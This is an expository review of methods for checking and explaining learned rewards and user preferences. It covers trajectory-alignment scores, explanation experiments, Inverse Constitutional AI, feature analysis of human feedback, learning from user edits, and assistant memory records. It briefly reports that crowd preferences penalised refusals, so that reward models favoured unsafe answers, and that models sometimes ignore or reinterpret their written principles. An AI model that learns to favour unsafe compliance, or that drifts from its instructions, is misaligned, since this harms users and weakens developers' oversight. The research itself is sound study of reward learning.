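The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A score below 1 means that something is wrong, but the user has to look at the disputed pair to find out what. Here, the reward ranks risky driving, with its one-in-ten chance of a crash, above staying parked. To correct this, the user has to calculate that risky driving ranks below staying parked only if the penalty for a crash is more than 90. Any penalty above that, whether 91 or 9,000, gives a score of 1, because TAC ignores the size of the differences between options.

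TAC doesn't need the true reward, and it avoids one problem with showing users the numbers. All three versions of the earlier side-table reward get the same score because they give each whole trip the same total. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change the score if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

But the score can only reveal faults that show up in the ranked trajectories. In the earlier example, the robot's questions always showed two carries at the same distance from the laptop. A reward that ignores the laptop would score a perfect 1 on those carries. The researchers therefore recommend ranking very different kinds of behaviour. In their test environment, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. Careless ranking will also produce a misleading score.

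### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

The 2025 study tested TAC with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. They chose one reward from each pair for a simple creature on a four-by-four grid, which must drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. A ranking of 12 trajectories represented an expert's wishes. Everyone made choices under three conditions, seeing the rewards alone, the rewards with TAC scores, or the rewards with TAC scores and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice was successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other one.

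| What people saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The score made a large difference, but a person could succeed by picking the reward with the higher number, without understanding either. Showing the rewards alone was a better test of people's understanding, and more than half of these specialists did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One complained that it was hard to "look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The beginners in Rani and colleagues' reading test did much better, but on simpler tasks. The rewards here differed in scale, and some favoured immediate gains, so participants had to work out how eating and drinking would affect each other over many steps. Most preferred to have the chart, and one said that it showed exactly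 which trajectories were in dispute.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) moved from studying how people choose a reward to studying how they correct one. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander*. They could watch 15 pairs of clips, and an expert had marked the better landing in each pair. After each adjustment, all of them saw the total reward of each clip, and six also saw the TAC score.

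Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported about 30% less workload. Both groups had the information needed to work out where the reward disagreed with the expert, so the benefit came from having the disagreements counted for them. But the groups were tiny. The reported average and standard error imply that, of the five people without the score, one produced a reward that worked almost every time and four produced rewards that almost never did, so one more working reward in that group would have closed much of the gap.

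People still made 44 adjustments on average with the score, compared with 50 without it. Few users of a household robot would have the patience for this, so the researchers also built a version of the score that a program can maximise directly, leaving the person to supply only the comparisons. In three simulated control tasks, rewards learned this way led to behaviour at least as good as that from rewards learned by the standard method. This spares the user the tedious adjustments but leaves them with another learned reward to check.

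### Liking an explanation and using it

Designers often choose explanations by asking people which they prefer, but this can favour less useful ones. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this at the Georgia Institute of Technology with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car. They presented the same description of the car's policy as a decision tree, a short program, a paragraph, and a simplified text with clearer formatting. Participants watched four clips and predicted the car's next moves, first without the explanation and then with it.

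People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the simplified text, after adjusting for other differences (p < 0.001). But people rated the simplified text as more useful (p < 0.05). The text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, so a tree isn't the best choice for everyone.

Half the participants had first watched a video of the car crashing, and the other half had watched it reach the finish line. The same policy drove the car in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the explained car, but predicted its moves no better or worse than the others did.

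The people in the grid game were just as poor at judging which display served them best. They were about equally satisfied with the same board and the contrasting board. They rated the same board higher for helping them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 out of 7, p = 0.042), though it led them to accept twice as many harmful updates.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar, Schrum and Gombolay, 2025) questions the assumption that one kind of explanation suits everyone. It reports that people followed wrong advice significantly less often when the system chose explanations by balancing what each person liked with what they performed well with, rather than by preference alone. But the system has to test users on questions with known answers to do this, and no one has such answers for a user's own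 preferences.

### Following wrong advice

Another Georgia Tech experiment measured over-reliance directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) asked 286 people common-sense questions about imaginary people, and a virtual agent advised them on the answers. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, a similar past case or a table of probabilities, and an eighth group saw none. The agent gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made each one support the agent's advice, even when the advice was wrong.

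The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed right or wrong advice, or in how many questions they answered correctly. But people rated an agent that described what would have changed its answer as significantly more explainable than an agent that explained nothing. The more explainable people found their agent, the more they trusted it (a correlation of 0.56), but explainability ratings correlated only very weakly with correct answers (0.15). Part of that weak correlation may exist only because the agent was usually right, so trusting it led to more correct answers.

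This result gives little support to either view, because the explanations neither helped people catch the wrong advice nor made them follow it more often. In their discussion of social impact, Silva and colleagues warn that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on a wrong agent, but participants' choices don't show this. Their ratings of how far they agreed with the wrong advice do hint at it. On average, people who saw decision trees agreed slightly, while people who saw a sentence about the most relevant feature disagreed (p = 0.02). Silva and colleagues also suggest that people may accept advice they disagree with, but they base this on comparing group averages, which is weak evidence about what any one person did.

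Decision trees therefore helped people predict the car's behavior but, if anything, made wrong advice more convincing. This is likely because the car's tree was its actual policy, so people could follow the branches to see what the car would do. The trees in the advice experiment were arguments for an answer the agent had already given. A language model's explanation of its reward may be closer to the advice trees, since a plausible paragraph may not describe what the model computes.

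Higher trust can be justified. People who saw what the coffee-making character had expected trusted it more than the others did (p = 0.034), although they had watched it go wrong in all four scenarios. Their confidence might have been misplaced, or they might have correctly concluded that the character would work in a kitchen where nobody had moved anything. The grid game offers a better test, because at the end participants could either let the agent play for a cash bonus or play for it themselves. In the contrasting-board group, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. The contrasting board therefore helped people trust the agent when it deserved trust, which is what should happen if explanations expose errors.

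The displays that exposed errors all compared the system's behaviour with an earlier policy, the scene the character expected, or a person's own ranking. The displays that mostly raised confidence showed a single decision with a reason for it. A comparison isn't enough by itself, since the same-board group also saw two policies side by side and accepted most of the harmful updates. The comparison has to include a situation where the fault changes what the system does, and in most of these experiments the researchers could arrange that because they knew what the fault was.

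## Evidence from usage logs and language models

Logs of everyday use of a museum display or a chatbot contain far more choices than any experiment could collect. But the users' true rewards are unknown, so a description of their preferences is much harder to check.

### What a museum's logs reveal

*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li and de Rijke, 2017) was an early attempt to recover rewards from usage logs. It used five months of logs from an archaeological museum, where visitors could look up information on eight topics, with three objects for each. Only 4,694 of about 21,000 sessions contained both some activity and the visitor's age.

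The researchers described each situation by its topic, which of the three objects was on show, and whether the visitor spent under 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds or longer on it. They then looked for the weights that best explained the visits, separately for 3,559 adult sessions and 1,135 child sessions. Four of the eight topic weights were:

| Topic | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 |
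| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 |

Li and de Rijke suggest that children give death a higher weight because they are more curious about scary things. Reward ambiguity makes this explanation doubtful. Every situation has exactly one topic, so adding the same number to all eight topic weights doesn't change how visits of equal length compare. The children's weights are higher for seven of the eight topics. Subtracting each group's average topic weight shrinks the gap on death from 0.51 to 0.15. Death also ranks only sixth among the children's topics.

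Logs also can't show why someone did something. A visitor who spends two minutes at a display may be fascinated, confused or waiting for a friend. Logs also can't show that a visitor wanted something the museum didn't offer. The researchers call their experiment preliminary. They didn't compare the weights with anything visitors said they wanted, and the weights describe age groups, not individuals.

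### Turning choices into written principles

Developers of language models collect choices more deliberately, by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model (a neural network that scores answers) to predict the choice. The network outputs only a score, with no reason for it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to supply reasons in *Inverse Constitutional AI* by compressing the choices into a short list of written principles.

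The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a list of principles, its constitution. The inverse problem starts from people's judgements and looks for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(people's choices, choices a language model makes using c)

The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
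2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and reports which answer it favours or that it doesn't apply.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or are wrong more often than right, and keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

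The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people had each judged. The language model GPT-4o already agreed with most of these judgements without a constitution, so high agreement when using one would prove little. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice. A constitution learned from 65 reversed choices raised GPT-4o's agreement with 65 unseen ones from 27% to 66%, so the principles contained real information about the choices, although GPT-4o still disagreed with a third of them. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering, the constitutions did no better than guessing on reversed choices. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for one choice, but that reason may not predict others.

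Some principles described preferences that few people would endorse. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations with a diverse group of people. A preference for numbered lists predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied, but it applied to only 12% of all the choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that such principles may not be the reasons for people's choices. Someone may choose a longer answer because it contains a fact that the shorter one leaves out. Reward ambiguity also applies to constitutions, since several different ones may fit the same choices equally well.

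### Features that predict choices

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the answers rather than guesses about people's reasons. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down each resulting list into a few features from a fixed set, learns how paired answers tend to differ. The researchers used 32 features for each dataset, of which about four apply to any one pair.

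Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results don't match the feature. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a + wⱼzⱼ + cℓ]))

Here zⱼ is the amount of feature j in answer A minus the amount in answer B, wⱼ is that feature's weight, ℓ is the difference in length, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. This is the noisily rational model with two options, so the method in effect learns a reward whose features the program found itself.

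Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all the features together scored 0.672 at predicting choices, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. This is about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A person who had only the phrases, rather than the numerical features, would probably predict less well because, as the researchers point out, a short phrase rarely captures a feature completely.

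The phrases have some connection with people's own reasons. Some participants in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features that applied to the pair, while 33% matched at least one of four features that didn't apply.

The most worrying preference, found in data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A reward model trained on these choices picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 choices in which this preference was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss of other abilities. This is good evidence that a readable description can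 help someone correct a reward. But the correction overruled the users who made the choices, so it brought the reward closer to what developers want rather than to what those users chose.

A description can also mislead its reader. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Someone who saw only the description might take the result as hostility to environmentalism, although three quarters of the participants were politically in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

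The first two steps are useful before anyone has made a choice, because they show which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. If both answers in every pair recommend budget hotels, people's choices can't show that someone prefers luxury, just as the coffee robot learned nothing about the laptop from carries that passed it at the same distance.

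### Asking people for their reasons

*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) notes that a choice between two answers may depend on several interacting criteria but reveals only the final decision. One remedy is to ask people why they made their choice. In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a Duke University study (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026), a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English, while a longer one names the two unfamiliar words. A person preferred the longer answer and explained that the other sounded dismissive. Without that explanation, it would be natural to infer that they preferred detail.

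The researchers' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to rewrite such reasons as general principles, then groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. Half of the final list comes instead from people's general statements about how AI should behave. These statements are necessary because some concerns rarely come up when people compare answers from a model that already behaves well. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons people gave for their choices, but in 10.7% of their general statements.

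In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the resulting constitution to one that Findeis and colleagues' method produced from choices alone. The new constitution also drew on the general statements, so the survey doesn't show that asking for reasons caused this preference. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness when explaining their preference favoured the new constitution, and these topics were much more common in the general statements.

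Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time. They rated both sets highly for personal agreement, with averages of 4.4 out of 5 for the new constitution and 4.6 for the old one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One possible explanation for the high ratings, from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is that most people will agree with an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy" whether or not they have a considered view on it. The paper adds that their agreement may depend on wording, such as whether the principle is "be honest" or "do not deceive". A user who approves each line of a learned constitution may therefore have checked little. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

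### One user and the average

Most of these descriptions combine many people's choices, so they can be wrong about a particular user. If 60% of anonymous choices favour lists over paragraphs, we can't tell from that figure whether everyone slightly prefers lists or most people strongly prefer lists while a minority strongly prefers paragraphs.

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could separate the two. On average, people strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They then gave each person their own weight for this feature, starting from the average and adjusting it with up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the score for predicting the person's other choices by about 0.01. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature, which they picked partly because personalising it is harmless. Personalising political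 views could leave users hearing only what they already believe.

Datasets can disagree as much as individuals do. A flippant joke made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants. A developer who mixes these datasets may learn a preference that fits none of the groups whose judgments they contain.

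Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena users, from nine choices by one and twelve by the other. Each constitution improved a language model's agreement with the choices of the user it was written for, but didn't transfer well to the other user's. The researchers had too few choices to set any aside for testing, which makes it hard to rule out luck. A principle that favoured answers at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching all nine choices, so one of several hundred candidates could easily do so.

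### Learning from a user's edits

Someone who uses a language model to write emails gives feedback whenever they change its draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use these changes to write a description of what the user wants. Their system, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones and the descriptions it stored with them.
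2. A language model merges these descriptions into one.
3. The system adds the merged description to its instructions and writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are small, the system stores the same description again. Otherwise, a language model writes a new one to explain the edits.

The researchers tested CIPHER on summaries of five kinds of document and emails based on four kinds of notes. GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind. For example, it wanted encyclopaedia articles as brief bullet points and news stories retold for young children. The table gives the total editing over 200 documents, measured in tokens (words or parts of words) added, removed or replaced:

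| What the system used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Descriptions from similar documents (CIPHER, best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, using a single description of the user's preferences throughout worked worse than using none, so averaging can misrepresent even one person's preferences when they depend on the situation.

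The descriptions were only moderately accurate. A description counted as accurate if it was closer in meaning to the right hidden preference than to the others. The most accurate of the four versions of CIPHER succeeded 48% of the time on summaries, where guessing would give 20%, and 36% of the time on emails, where guessing would give 25%. In each task, the version with the most accurate descriptions was also the one whose output needed the most editing. The results varied a lot between runs and the measure of accuracy is crude, but a system can apparently satisfy a user fairly well with a description that is partly wrong.

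One error lasted almost the whole test. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted a tweet's style, with emojis. The descriptions from rounds 20, 111 and 193 include the emojis but also ask for bullet points, which belonged to the preference for encyclopaedia articles. A person who read the description could have deleted those words in seconds. Gao and colleagues mention that users could view and change what the system has learned, but they didn't test this. Their tests with people were small. Three people who edited drafts to fit an assigned preference left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts written from the true preference.

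### Records that users can open

Several companies' assistants now keep a record of what they have learned about a user. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves memories by topic during conversations, and that users can read, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion. A correction applies to all later conversations. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user has to correct their company's old name only once. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it.

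OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can correct and a list of sources that may appear below an answer. According to the page, the summary may omit details, and the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer. Users can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit and delete saved information, such as a request for vegetarian recipes.

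These records mix facts about the user with preferences and rarely show how much one preference counts against another, so they aren't reward functions. For example, the assistant can't tell from the entry "likes short answers" how much detail to sacrifice for brevity.

Users explicitly request few of the memory entries. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. About half of the memories in the first study contained psychological information, such as a user's fears or goals.

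Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory can match the conversation and still be wrong about the user. For example, someone who asks for vegetarian recipes may be cooking for a guest.

Nobody seems to have published how often users open these records or correct mistakes in them. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "forget", which would miss corrections made on the settings page. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, many of whom misunderstood how LLM memory works. Some thought it lasted only until the end of a conversation, and one wasn't sure it existed. Participants wanted to be able to review and edit their stored memories, but that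 doesn't show they would do so regularly.

*What should AI forget?* (2026) compared ways of controlling an AI system's memory. After using them, participants rated how much effort they took, how clear the contents of memory were and how much they trusted the system. As in the earlier experiments with explanations, high ratings would not show that users can spot a false entry. All the participants had wanted an AI system to forget something, so they probably care more about these controls than most users do.

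### Whether the words drive the system

A user who corrects a description expects the system to change, but whether it does depends on how the two are connected. The principles of Findeis and colleagues and the phrases of Movva and colleagues summarise a set of choices. A reward model trained on the same choices is a separate network, so deleting "prefers long answers" from the list does not change its scores. To change them, developers have to alter the data and retrain the model, as Movva and colleagues did with the refusals. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) connects the description and the score more closely by using a model that calculates its score from features that can be described in this way, though a language model still has to name them.

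In CIPHER, the description is part of the instructions that produce the next draft, so editing it has a direct effect. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies written principles without retraining the model. The model checks its answer against each principle and revises it if it finds a violation, so changing a principle changes what the model checks for (Duke University, *Duke Researcher Advances New Approaches to Making AI Safer and More Accountable*).

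But a model may not follow its instructions, or may interpret them in its own way. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing when Findeis and colleagues gave it the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o on the reversed choices. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden "Alignment Discretion" Shaping AI Behavior* reports large differences in how people, reward models and language models apply the same principles when these conflict. Newer assistants are better at following what they remember, but still imperfect. ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

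An assistant's memory record is somewhere between a summary and an instruction. The assistant uses what is in it, but may also use information that isn't. Google lists photos, search data and YouTube history among the sources Gemini can use to personalise its answers. A user can test an entry by deleting it and asking the same question in a new conversation. If the answer doesn't change, the assistant may have ignored the entry before, or it may have found the same information in an old chat. OpenAI advises users who want to remove something completely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and anything else that contains it.
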